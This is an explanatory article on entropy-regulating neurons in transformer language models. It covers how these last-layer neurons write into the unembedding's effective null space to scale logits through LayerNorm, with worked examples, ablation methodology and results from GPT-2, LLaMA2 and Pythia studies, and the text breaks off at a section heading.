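# The role of entropy-regulating neurons in transformer language models

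## How a language model arrives at a probability for the next token

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all of the probability may be on one token, or it may be spread over hundreds. Entropy measures this spread, and high entropy means low confidence. In the last layer of many models, a small number of neurons (single units of the network) change the entropy substantially but have little effect on which token is most probable.

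Some entropy-regulating neurons raise the entropy of the model's output. They do this strongly when text repeats, where the model would otherwise be very confident. This slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and limits the loss on predictions that were confident and wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024). Much of their detailed work is on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is far smaller than current models, but its last layer does nearly the same arithmetic, and it is small enough to follow by hand.

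### From the residual stream to the logits

Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat on the" and follow its final token, "the", through GPT-2 Small. The model starts from a vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. Twelve layers then work on this vector in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information already at the position. No component overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it, so after the last layer $L$ the vector is

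$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's MLP. This running vector is the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the idea, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still builds its account of the transformer on it. The attraction is that a sum has terms, and a researcher can ask what each term contributed.

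The term that matters here is the last MLP. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\hat{x}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\hat{x} + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is a normalised copy of the residual stream. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the 768 numbers into a longer list (3,072 of them in GPT-2 Small), the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of the list separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the list back into an update of 768 numbers. A neuron is one entry of the long list. It has an activation value $n_i$, which differs from token to token, and an output weight vector $w_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ and stays fixed once training ends. What the neuron adds to the residual stream is simply $n_i w_i$. A neuron can therefore move the stream along one line only, and the input decides how far.

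Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP that computes the activation in a more complex way, but each neuron still contributes a number times a fixed vector. Researchers name neurons by layer and index, counting layers from zero, so 11.2378 is neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues study only last-layer neurons because only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after them, so no later head or MLP can alter what they have added.

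The final normalisation in GPT-2 is a LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean of the vector's entries and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ their variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that rescale and shift each entry ($\odot$ means entry by entry). The LLaMA models use a variant, RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute. It skips the centring and divides by the root mean square:

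$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} x_j^2}} \odot \gamma,$$

with $d$ the number of entries. When the entries average zero, the two methods divide by the same number (leaving aside $\epsilon$).

Because normalisation divides every entry by the standard deviation of the whole stream, a component can shrink entries it adds nothing to. A toy stream of four entries, $(2, -2, 0, 0)$, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41, so normalisation gives $(1.41, -1.41, 0, 0)$. If a component then adds $(0, 0, 3, -3)$ to the original stream, the standard deviation rises to 2.55 and the result is $(0.78, -0.78, 1.18, -1.18)$. The first two entries have shrunk by almost half. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that an analyst can absorb the centring, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring matrices, but not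 this division, because the divisor depends on the whole vector and changes with every token.

After the normalisation comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Multiplying the normalised stream by $W_U$ gives each token a raw score, its logit $z_i$. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Only differences between logits matter. If every logit rises by 5, the factor $e^5$ appears above and below the line and cancels.

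### Entropy, loss and temperature

The entropy of the distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when all tokens are equally likely. It depends only on the model's output, while the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_c$, also depends on $c$, the token that actually came next. Training reduces the average of this loss.

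Suppose only three tokens, "mat", "floor" and "sofa", could follow "The cat sat on the", and their logits are 4, 2 and 0. The second row of the table shows the same logits divided by two.

| Logits | p(mat) | p(floor) | p(sofa) | Entropy | Loss if "mat" follows | Loss if "floor" follows | Loss if "sofa" follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 4.14 |
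| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

Both rows rank the tokens in the same order, with "mat" first, but the flatter distribution has nearly twice the entropy. Its loss is 0.26 higher when "mat" follows, 0.74 lower when "floor" follows, and 1.74 lower when "sofa" follows. Whether flattening lowers the average loss depends on how often "mat" is right. If "floor" followed whenever "mat" did not, flattening would lower the average loss once "mat" was right less than about 74% of the time, whereas the confident row gives "mat" a probability of 87%.

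Flattening the distribution therefore helps when a model is overconfident, which is a form of poor calibration. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right. Entropy is the average loss the model would have if tokens occurred with the probabilities it assigned, so *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures miscalibration as the gap between entropy and actual log loss.

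Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, reserve "confidence" for a model's belief that its answer is correct, and use "uncertainty" for the spread of its predictive state. Stolfo and colleagues use entropy as a proxy for confidence and acknowledge that it is a rough one. In research on entropy-regulating neurons, "less confident" means that the next-token distribution is flatter, and does not refer to any belief about whether a whole answer is true.

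The number that divides all the logits is the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The ratio of token $i$'s probability to token $j$'s is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Raising $T$ moves every such ratio closer to 1 without crossing it, so the tokens keep their order. The distribution concentrates on the top token as $T$ approaches zero and becomes uniform as $T$ grows without limit. Engineers use this to correct overconfident classifiers after training. As *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes, they choose the single value of $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out data and apply it to every input.

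The divisor in the final LayerNorm acts much like a temperature. Apart from a fixed offset that $\beta$ contributes to each token's logit, every logit is a quantity divided by that one number, so a larger divisor flattens the distribution much as a higher temperature would. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) draws the same comparison. Unlike the temperature an engineer sets, which is constant for all text, the divisor is recomputed at each token. A neuron that could enlarge it without otherwise changing the logits would therefore act as a temperature control that responds to context. Entropy neurons come close to this by adding to the residual stream along directions that $W_U$ maps to nearly zero.

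### Repeated text and induction heads

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat on the", the best guess for the next token is "mat", because "mat" followed the same words earlier in the text. Induction means detecting that a sequence occurred earlier in the input and predicting that it will continue as before.

At each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, and adds a mixture of information from them, in proportion to the weights, to the residual stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that attends to the token right after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to. At the second "on the", an induction head attends to "mat", the word that followed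 last time, rather than to the earlier "the".

The induction head can find "mat" because a head in an earlier layer copies some information about the preceding token into each position. The position of "mat" therefore contains information about "the", and the induction head attends to positions where this information matches the current token. This procedure doesn't depend on the particular words, so Olsson and colleagues test for it with random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of English doesn't help. Kuleshova and colleagues turn this test into a score by taking, for each token in the second half, the attention weight on the token that followed its earlier copy, and averaging these weights over the sequence.

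Copying usually works, and a model can give the copied token a very high probability. But the second sentence might end with "sofa" instead. Stolfo and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has "Mr." again, where a different name could follow. A confident error of this kind is penalized heavily, for the reason shown in the table's last column.

### Ablation and its controls

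Researchers learn what a component does by disabling it and seeing how the output changes, a method called ablation. The main choice is what to put in the component's place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, list the usual options: zero, the component's average value, or its value on another, randomly drawn input. Setting a neuron to zero is a drastic change if its activation is rarely near zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing an attention head removes both its average contribution and its variation across inputs, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

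For neuron $i$ in the last layer, mean ablation replaces the final residual stream $x$ with

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_i,$$

where $\bar{n}_i$ is the neuron's average activation over some reference text. Say the average is 2. At a token where the activation is 9, mean ablation takes away $7w_i$. At a token where the activation is 0, it adds $2w_i$, so the "disabled" neuron is now more active than before. Clipped mean ablation avoids this by intervening only when the activation exceeds the average. It suits the question of what a neuron does when it fires strongly. The result then reads in reverse: if clipping a neuron makes entropy fall, the neuron's activity was holding entropy up.

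Ablation can exaggerate a component's importance. Replacing a component's output deletes information that later steps need, and it may also insert false information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one. To isolate the damage from deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm, since it inserts as little false information as possible. On a test in which GPT-2 Small has to supply the right name at the end of a sentence, ablating the median head or MLP block with this constant did only a third as much damage as mean ablation, and about a ninth as much as zero ablation. These figures are for whole heads and blocks. Holding one last-layer neuron at its average disturbs the model much less, and there are no later layers for it to disrupt, but the size of an ablation effect is still less reliable than its direction.

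Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so the effect of a removal means little without a comparison. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a comparison for three models that had to learn patterns in synthetic token sequences. When all the induction heads were zeroed, accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and stayed only somewhat above chance in the model with 3 billion. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads reduced accuracy slightly or not at all.

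Even a good random control can't show whether components are specific to one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used automated methods to identify the attention heads and MLP blocks responsible for each of six tasks. For most tasks, removing these components hurt performance more than removing a random set matched in number and type. But with one of the two selection methods, removing the components identified for a different task hurt almost as much, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. Those components mattered but were not specific to the task, whereas sets of individual neurons were far more specific.

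Stolfo and colleagues compare six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons. The match is imperfect because entropy neurons have unusually long output vectors, so the two groups differ in the length of these vectors as well as their direction. It is more informative to measure how much of each neuron's effect on the loss disappears when the LayerNorm divisor is held fixed.

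## How an entropy neuron lowers confidence without changing the prediction

An entropy neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream, and nearly all of that vector lies along directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. The vector therefore adds almost nothing directly to any logit. But it usually makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number. This shrinks all the logits by roughly the same factor, as a higher temperature would.

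To put this in symbols, let $h$ be the final residual stream without the neuron's contribution, $w$ the neuron's output weight vector and $n$ its activation. Assume that the entries of $h$ and of $w$ average zero, so that LayerNorm's centring changes nothing. The logits are then

$$z = \frac{W_U(h + nw)}{r'} + b, \qquad r' = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert h + nw\rVert^2}{d}},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length (norm) of a vector, $d$ is the number of entries, $W_U$ has absorbed the learned scale $\gamma$, and $b$ is the fixed offset that comes from $\beta$. If $W_U w$ is close to zero, the neuron drops out of the numerator:

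$$z \approx \frac{r}{r'}\cdot\frac{W_U h}{r} + b.$$

Here $r$ is the divisor the model would have used without the neuron. The same factor, $r/r'$, multiplies the scores of all 50,257 tokens.

An entropy neuron preserves the prediction only approximately, because $W_U w$ is small but not exactly zero, and the offset $b$ does not shrink with the rest. Either could swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. Stolfo and colleagues tested how well the approximation holds in Meta's LLaMA2 7B. They fixed each last-layer neuron at its average over 4,000 tokens, then measured the change in entropy and how often the top token changed. They found a group of neurons that changed the entropy with very little effect on the top token, and the effect of these neurons depended on the final normalisation.

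### The effective null space

It is odd that such directions exist, because GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, $W_U$, maps 768 numbers to 50,257, and one would expect every direction in the smaller space to affect at least one token's logit. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to exactly zero. For $W_U$, this set contains nonzero vectors only if the matrix's columns are linearly dependent, which nothing in the architecture requires.

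The singular value decomposition shows how strongly a matrix acts on each direction. It factors the unembedding as

$$W_U = U \Sigma V^{T}.$$

The columns of $V$ are 768 perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_{768}$ in the residual stream. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular patterns over the vocabulary, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_{768}$. A step of length one along $v_j$ changes the logits by the pattern $u_j$ with strength $s_j$. For any vector $x$, with $c_j$ the amount of $x$ along $v_j$, it follows that

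$$\lVert W_U x\rVert^2 = \sum_j s_j^2 c_j^2 .$$

A vector can thus be very long and still produce tiny logits, provided that its length is all in directions with tiny singular values.

Before decomposing $W_U$, Stolfo and colleagues subtract each column's mean from its entries. This removes anything that adds the same amount to every logit, which the softmax would cancel anyway.

In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around index 755 of 768, so the model can write to about a dozen directions with almost no effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues call the span of the last 12 directions in this model the effective null space, "effective" because the singular values there are not exactly zero. A randomly oriented vector would have on average 12/768 (1.6%) of its squared length in that space. The six entropy neurons they study have almost their whole output there.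 The last-layer neurons with the largest share of their output in the effective null space also depended most on LayerNorm for their effect.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that training leaves a dozen of the model's 768 directions nearly unused because of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen entries to zero. Dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which could show up as linear dependence in $W_U$. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The singular values of $W_U$ were generally lower in the version trained with dropout, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. This supports the idea that dropout enlarges the null space, although the evidence comes from a single pair of models. It doesn't show that dropout produces entropy neurons,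 because the comparison didn't examine neurons.

Entropy neurons may share the null space with other signals. Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier work by Nicola Cancedda that connected the same bottom directions with attention sinks, the tendency of many heads to put much of their attention on the first token. So the stream may already contain something in the null space when an entropy neuron adds to it, and this influences the direction of the neuron's effect.

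### A worked example

In a small example, the residual stream has three entries, $(4, 2, 0)$, and the vocabulary has two tokens. RMSNorm, with its learned scale set to 1, normalises the residual stream. The first token's logit is 5 times the first normalised entry, and the second token's logit is 5 times the second. Neither logit uses the third normalised entry, so the third direction is an exact null space of the unembedding matrix, with singular value 0. A neuron with output vector $w = (0, 0, 1)$ adds its activation only to the third entry of the residual stream.

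| Neuron's activation | Residual stream | Divisor | Logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 2.58 | 7.75, 3.87 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 6 | (4, 2, 6) | 4.32 | 4.63, 2.31 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 12 | (4, 2, 12) | 7.39 | 2.70, 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

At an activation of 6, the top token's probability falls from about 0.98 to 0.91 and the entropy triples. That token remains the most likely however large the activation becomes.

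A larger divisor always raises the entropy here, and the reason is general. Leave the fixed offset aside and let the divisor grow by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. The entropy then changes by

$$\Delta H \approx \varepsilon\, \mathrm{Var}_p(z),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$ is the variance of the logits, weighted by the model's own probabilities. A variance can't be negative. In the first row of the table it is 0.30, so a divisor 10% larger adds about 0.03 nats.

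The corresponding change in the loss, when token $c$ comes next, is

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \varepsilon \Big( z_c - \sum_j p_j z_j \Big).$$

This is positive for a token whose logit is above the weighted average and negative for one below it. If tokens occur with the probabilities the model assigns, these changes cancel on average. A small change in temperature therefore alters a well-calibrated model's entropy but barely changes its average loss.

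### When the same neuron raises confidence

The divisor depends on the squared length of the stream, so everything turns on how the neuron changes that length. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert h + nw\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2n\,(w\cdot h) + n^2\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

and the change is the last two terms:

$$\Delta = 2n\,(w\cdot h) + n^2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The dot product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the stream already points along the neuron's output vector. The same formula applies to LayerNorm, because the variance of a centred vector is its squared length divided by $d$.

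In the worked example, $w\cdot h$ was zero, so only the second term affected the divisor. That term is always positive, but small unless the added vector is long. A perpendicular vector one tenth as long as the stream raises the divisor by 0.5%, and one as long as the stream raises it by 41%. This is a good reason for entropy neurons to have large output weights, even though training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights.

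The first term can be much larger. Suppose other components have already set the third entry of the stream to 6. An activation of 1 then raises the squared length by $2 \cdot 6 + 1 = 13$, compared with 1 if the entry had been 0.

The first term can also be negative. Start from $(4, 2, -6)$, whose squared length is 56, and let the neuron fire at 6. The change is $2 \cdot 6 \cdot (-6) + 36 = -36$, which leaves $(4, 2, 0)$ with a squared length of 20. The top probability rises from 0.91 to 0.98, and the neuron has made the model more confident. It did so by cancelling part of what was already in the null space. For a positive activation, this happens whenever

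$$0 < n < -\frac{2\,(w\cdot h)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Above the upper limit (12 in the example), the neuron overshoots so far that the stream ends up longer than it was at the start.

An entropy neuron can therefore either lower or raise confidence. GPT-2's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron can push hard only one way along its vector, and whether this push lengthens or shortens the residual stream depends on what else the stream contains. Stolfo and colleagues found both effects among their six neurons. The formula also means that the effect of one entropy neuron depends on the others, since they all add to the same dozen or so directions.

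### Total effect and direct effect

The weights make the mechanism plausible. Stolfo and colleagues measured a neuron's effect with LayerNorm working normally and again with its divisor frozen, to find out how much of the effect passes through the normalisation.

Both measurements compare the original final stream $x$ with $x^{-i}$, the stream after mean ablation of neuron $i$. The total effect is the average size of the resulting change in loss:

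$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)) - \mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{-i}))\big|\,\Big].$$

For the direct effect, they let the ablation change the numerator of LayerNorm but keep the variance from the run in which the neuron was intact:

$$\mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\mathcal{L}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(W_U\!\left(\frac{x^{-i} - m(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta\right)\right)\right|\,\right].$$

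The quantity $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ estimates the fraction of the neuron's effect that depends on the change of divisor. The three-entry example shows how it distinguishes two kinds of neuron. Suppose the first token is correct and ablation sets the activation to zero.

| What the neuron adds | Loss with neuron | Loss after ablation | Loss after ablation, divisor frozen | TE | DE | 1 − DE/TE |
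|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to the third entry, giving (4, 2, 6) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.074 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 to the second entry, giving (4, 2, 0) | 0.0206 | 0.0018 | 0.0030 | 0.0188 | 0.0176 | 6% |

The neuron in the second row supports the second token directly. Removing it also changes the divisor slightly, but most of its effect remains when the divisor is frozen, whereas the neuron in the first row then has no effect.

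The real measurement used GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a public corpus of web text. Total and direct effect did not differ significantly in the 100 randomly chosen neurons. They differed substantially in the six entropy neurons, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The share of the total effect that depends on LayerNorm reaches about 80% in this model, though it is considerably lower in some other model families.

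The difference in vector length between the two groups matters less here than in a plain ablation. A random neuron with a short vector barely moves the divisor, which partly explains why its two effects agree. But length alone would not give an entropy neuron a small direct effect, because a long vector outside the null space would change individual logits a great deal as well as the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues therefore chose the ratio, since the size of the indirect effect alone would also have picked out neurons that strongly promote one particular token.

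Both formulas take absolute values before averaging. This makes sense for a neuron that raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, since a signed average might be close to zero. But it means the experiment only shows which route the effect takes and can't show whether the effect raises or lowers the loss. The ratio is also not a true share, because it can be negative. This happens when the direct route and the route through the divisor push the loss in opposite directions and the direct effect is larger than the total effect.

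### Why direct logit attribution misses the effect

Direct logit attribution is a common way to find out what a component does. The researcher takes the component's output, divides it by the LayerNorm divisor recorded during the run, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result shows how much the component added to each token's logit. The method is fast, and the contributions of all components sum to the model's logits.

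For an entropy neuron this calculation returns roughly

$$\frac{W_U\,(n w)}{r'} \approx 0 .$$

The neuron acts by increasing $r'$, but direct logit attribution treats $r'$ as fixed. The method therefore assigns the neuron no contribution and shrinks the contributions of all the other components without attributing that change to it. Ranking last-layer neurons this way would put one of the strongest influences on the model's confidence near the bottom.

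Using the recorded divisor also causes errors for components other than entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with an exact calculation for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. To get the exact value, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation and measured the change in the correct token's logit. They call this value the "direct effect", but it lets the divisor change, so it resembles Stolfo and colleagues' total effect more than their direct effect. Direct logit attribution differed from the exact value by 49% of the exact effect's average size, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

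### Removing LayerNorm from the model

If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues found that all the LayerNorms in the GPT-2 models can be removed if the models are trained further to adjust. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, set to its average over many tokens, which makes the step linear.

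Replacing all the LayerNorms at once breaks the model, so they replaced them one at a time while continuing to train it on web text. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, they first replaced the normalisations before the MLPs, then those before the attention heads, and replaced the final one at step 188 of 500. An extra loss term discouraged the standard deviation at the final normalisation from varying between positions. As a control, they trained another copy for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms in place and without the extra term.

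GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm predicts text nearly as well as the original. On a filtered sample of the Pile, a large text collection, the loss was 2.54 for the original, 2.57 for the control and 2.64 for the model without LayerNorm.

Baroni and colleagues then looked for entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons. The same three, with indices 1083, 1108 and 3144, ranked highest in all three versions of the model. Their output vectors were still long, and in the model without LayerNorm they still pointed mostly into the effective null space. Mean ablation of any of the three raised the loss in the original model, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. The changes were smaller in the control and vanished in the model without LayerNorm. Baroni, Khara and colleagues report the same outcome in *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a retitled version for the ICLR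 conference in April 2026.

This result was partly inevitable, because with a constant divisor, a vector in the null space can't change any logit, whatever its length. The experiment also shows that 500 steps of further training did not give the neurons another way to act, such as turning their output vectors towards directions outside the null space of $W_U$. The weaker effect in the control is harder to explain, since that model kept its LayerNorms. Its slightly smaller effective null space may be part of the explanation, but Baroni and colleagues write in a summary of the work that they don't yet have a good one.

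Baroni and colleagues also ablated the three neurons together. In the original GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the average loss by only 0.1%. They take this as direct evidence that the neurons regulate confidence and have little influence on which token ranks first. The result is consistent with that claim, but any small temperature change in a fairly well-calibrated model would look similar, because the gains and losses on individual tokens cancel. The comparison with the model without LayerNorm is more informative, because ablating the neurons there changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

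The mechanism requires a divisor that depends on the whole vector, so it should not work in some newer designs. *Dynamic Tanh*, for instance, replaces normalisation with a function that acts on each entry separately. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) notes that such replacements eliminate statistics computed from the individual input. A neuron in such a model could still lower confidence, but not by enlarging a shared divisor.

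#### How much of the overconfidence comes from the neurons

The model without LayerNorm is overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the mean entropy of the output fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53. The expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability the model assigns to its predictions and how often they are correct, rose to 0.034 (confidence interval 0.033 to 0.035).

The starting point for that rise is uncertain because of what appears to be a misprint. Baroni and colleagues give the original model's error as 0.0019, far below its reported interval of 0.018 to 0.020. A value of 0.019 would fit the interval and be close to the 0.022 they report for the original GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family. The error would then have risen by about 80%, whereas the printed figure implies an eighteenfold rise. The later abstracts, for the workshop version by Baroni and colleagues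 and for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give no calibration figures that would settle the matter.

The disabled neurons can't account for the whole change. The entropy of GPT-2 Medium fell by 11.5%, but ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in the original model lowers it by little more than 3%. Weaker entropy neurons may contribute, but Baroni and colleagues also think the increase in overconfidence is too large for the neurons to be the only cause. They suggest that attention heads and MLPs now have to handle inputs of more variable size, which may make them worse at representing uncertainty.

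The results were slightly different in GPT-2 Small, where ablating the top three entropy neurons in the control version lowered its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the version without LayerNorm. The losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2%, so ablation reproduced the drop in entropy but not the rest of the effect of removing LayerNorm.

The effect is much smaller in GPT-2 XL. The calibration error was 0.022 in both the original and the control, and 0.025 without LayerNorm. The entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 in the control, so ordinary further training lowered it more than removing LayerNorm did. Extra training may also account for some of the drop from 2.86 to 2.53 in the Medium model, because that comparison is with the original and not with the control. In their slides for the 2026 conference, Baroni and colleagues still list the overconfidence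 of the models without LayerNorm as an open question.

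## How entropy neurons are identified and which models have them

Researchers noticed the unusual weights of entropy neurons before anyone knew what the neurons did. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) describe a tool that draws one run of GPT-2 as a graph of its most active components. They noticed in these graphs that some MLP neurons were active every time. To check this, they ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is" and looked at the most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time.

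These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors. Katz and Belinkov also converted each vector into a distribution over the vocabulary, as if it were a final residual stream, and the distributions were flatter than usual. They took this to mean that the neurons don't change the prediction much, and suggested that they act as regularisers, adding a roughly constant bias to the residual stream. But they did not disable any of the neurons or measure how they affected the entropy of the model's own output. The evidence that the neurons are always active comes from 100 prompts of one kind, measured just before the answer, so a neuron could be highly active in all of them and still vary a great deal over ordinary text.

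Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found such neurons independently and named them entropy neurons. They were studying replications of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, to see how often separately trained models learn the same neurons. As part of this work they examined the neurons with the largest weights. Most turned out to be uninteresting, and many of them simply fired at the start of a text. The neuron with the 15th-largest weight norm in one of the medium-sized models, 23.945, was different. Of the model's 98,304 neurons, it had the most uniform direct effect on the logits. (The index does not correspond to neuron 945 in OpenAI's own GPT-2 Medium, which has different weights.)

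A last-layer neuron can affect only the output, so it was strange that one with such large weights had almost no direct effect on it. Gurnee and colleagues guessed that the neuron acted through the final LayerNorm, like a temperature. To test this, they fixed its activation at different values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher activations, the LayerNorm divisor and the entropy both rose sharply, while the rank of the true next token stayed mostly the same. The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been under- or overconfident. They had excluded neurons with especially large weights or an especially uniform effect on the logits from the comparison group, so the experiment can't separate the contributions of these two properties.

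They also found a neuron in the second-to-last layer, 22.2882, whose output vector points almost opposite to that of 23.945 (cosine −0.886). Raising its activation lowered the divisor and the entropy, so they called it an anti-entropy neuron. This would be expected if the residual stream usually already points somewhat along 23.945's output vector, because 23.945 would then lengthen the stream and 22.2882 would shorten it. A small model contained a more extreme pair.

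Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that fixing an activation by hand shows what a neuron can do, but not that the model uses it to express uncertainty. They also could not explain why raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. Stolfo and colleagues then measured the effect of the neurons' natural activations and traced it to the effective null space, which also explains the cases where entropy fell.

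### Three measurements of the weights

Researchers search for entropy neurons using three quantities they can compute without running the model. Stolfo and colleagues analysed the weights on a laptop, whereas their longest experiment on the neurons' effects took about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU.

The simplest quantity is the weight norm $\lVert w\rVert$, the length of the neuron's output vector. The next is LogitVar, which measures how unevenly the neuron's direct effect falls on the vocabulary. With $u_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$,

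$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output vector and the token's row, and the variance is over all tokens in the vocabulary. A neuron that promotes only years has a high LogitVar. If a neuron pushes all logits about equally, its LogitVar is close to zero, and the push has little effect because the softmax cancels it. Dividing by $\lVert w\rVert$ prevents a neuron from getting a low score just because its weights are small.

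The third quantity, $\rho$, is the share of the vector's length that lies in the effective null space:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{T} w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ directions with the smallest singular values. In the three-entry example, the neuron that writes only to the third entry has a LogitVar of 0 and a $\rho$ of 1. The neuron that supports the second token has cosines of 0 and 1 with the two tokens, which gives a LogitVar of 0.25 and a $\rho$ of 0.

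LogitVar and $\rho$ are closely related. If all the rows $u_t$ had the same length, and after the centring of $W_U$ described earlier, LogitVar would be proportional to

$$\frac{\sum_j s_j^2 c_j^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

with $s_j$ the singular values and $c_j$ the amount of $w$ along each direction. LogitVar therefore takes every direction into account according to its effect on the logits, while $\rho$ depends on a cut-off. A neuron that writes just outside the cut-off could have a low LogitVar and also a low $\rho$.

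$\rho$ is a share of length, and the lengths of perpendicular components add as squares, so a neuron with a $\rho$ of 0.9 still has a component outside the null space that is 44% as long as the whole vector. The value also depends on $k$. Stolfo and colleagues set $k$ to 12 for GPT-2 Small, where a randomly oriented vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) sets $k$ to 40 for the same model, which raises the random value to about 0.23. The same neuron can therefore score higher in one study than in the other.

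### Why a large norm suggests that a neuron matters

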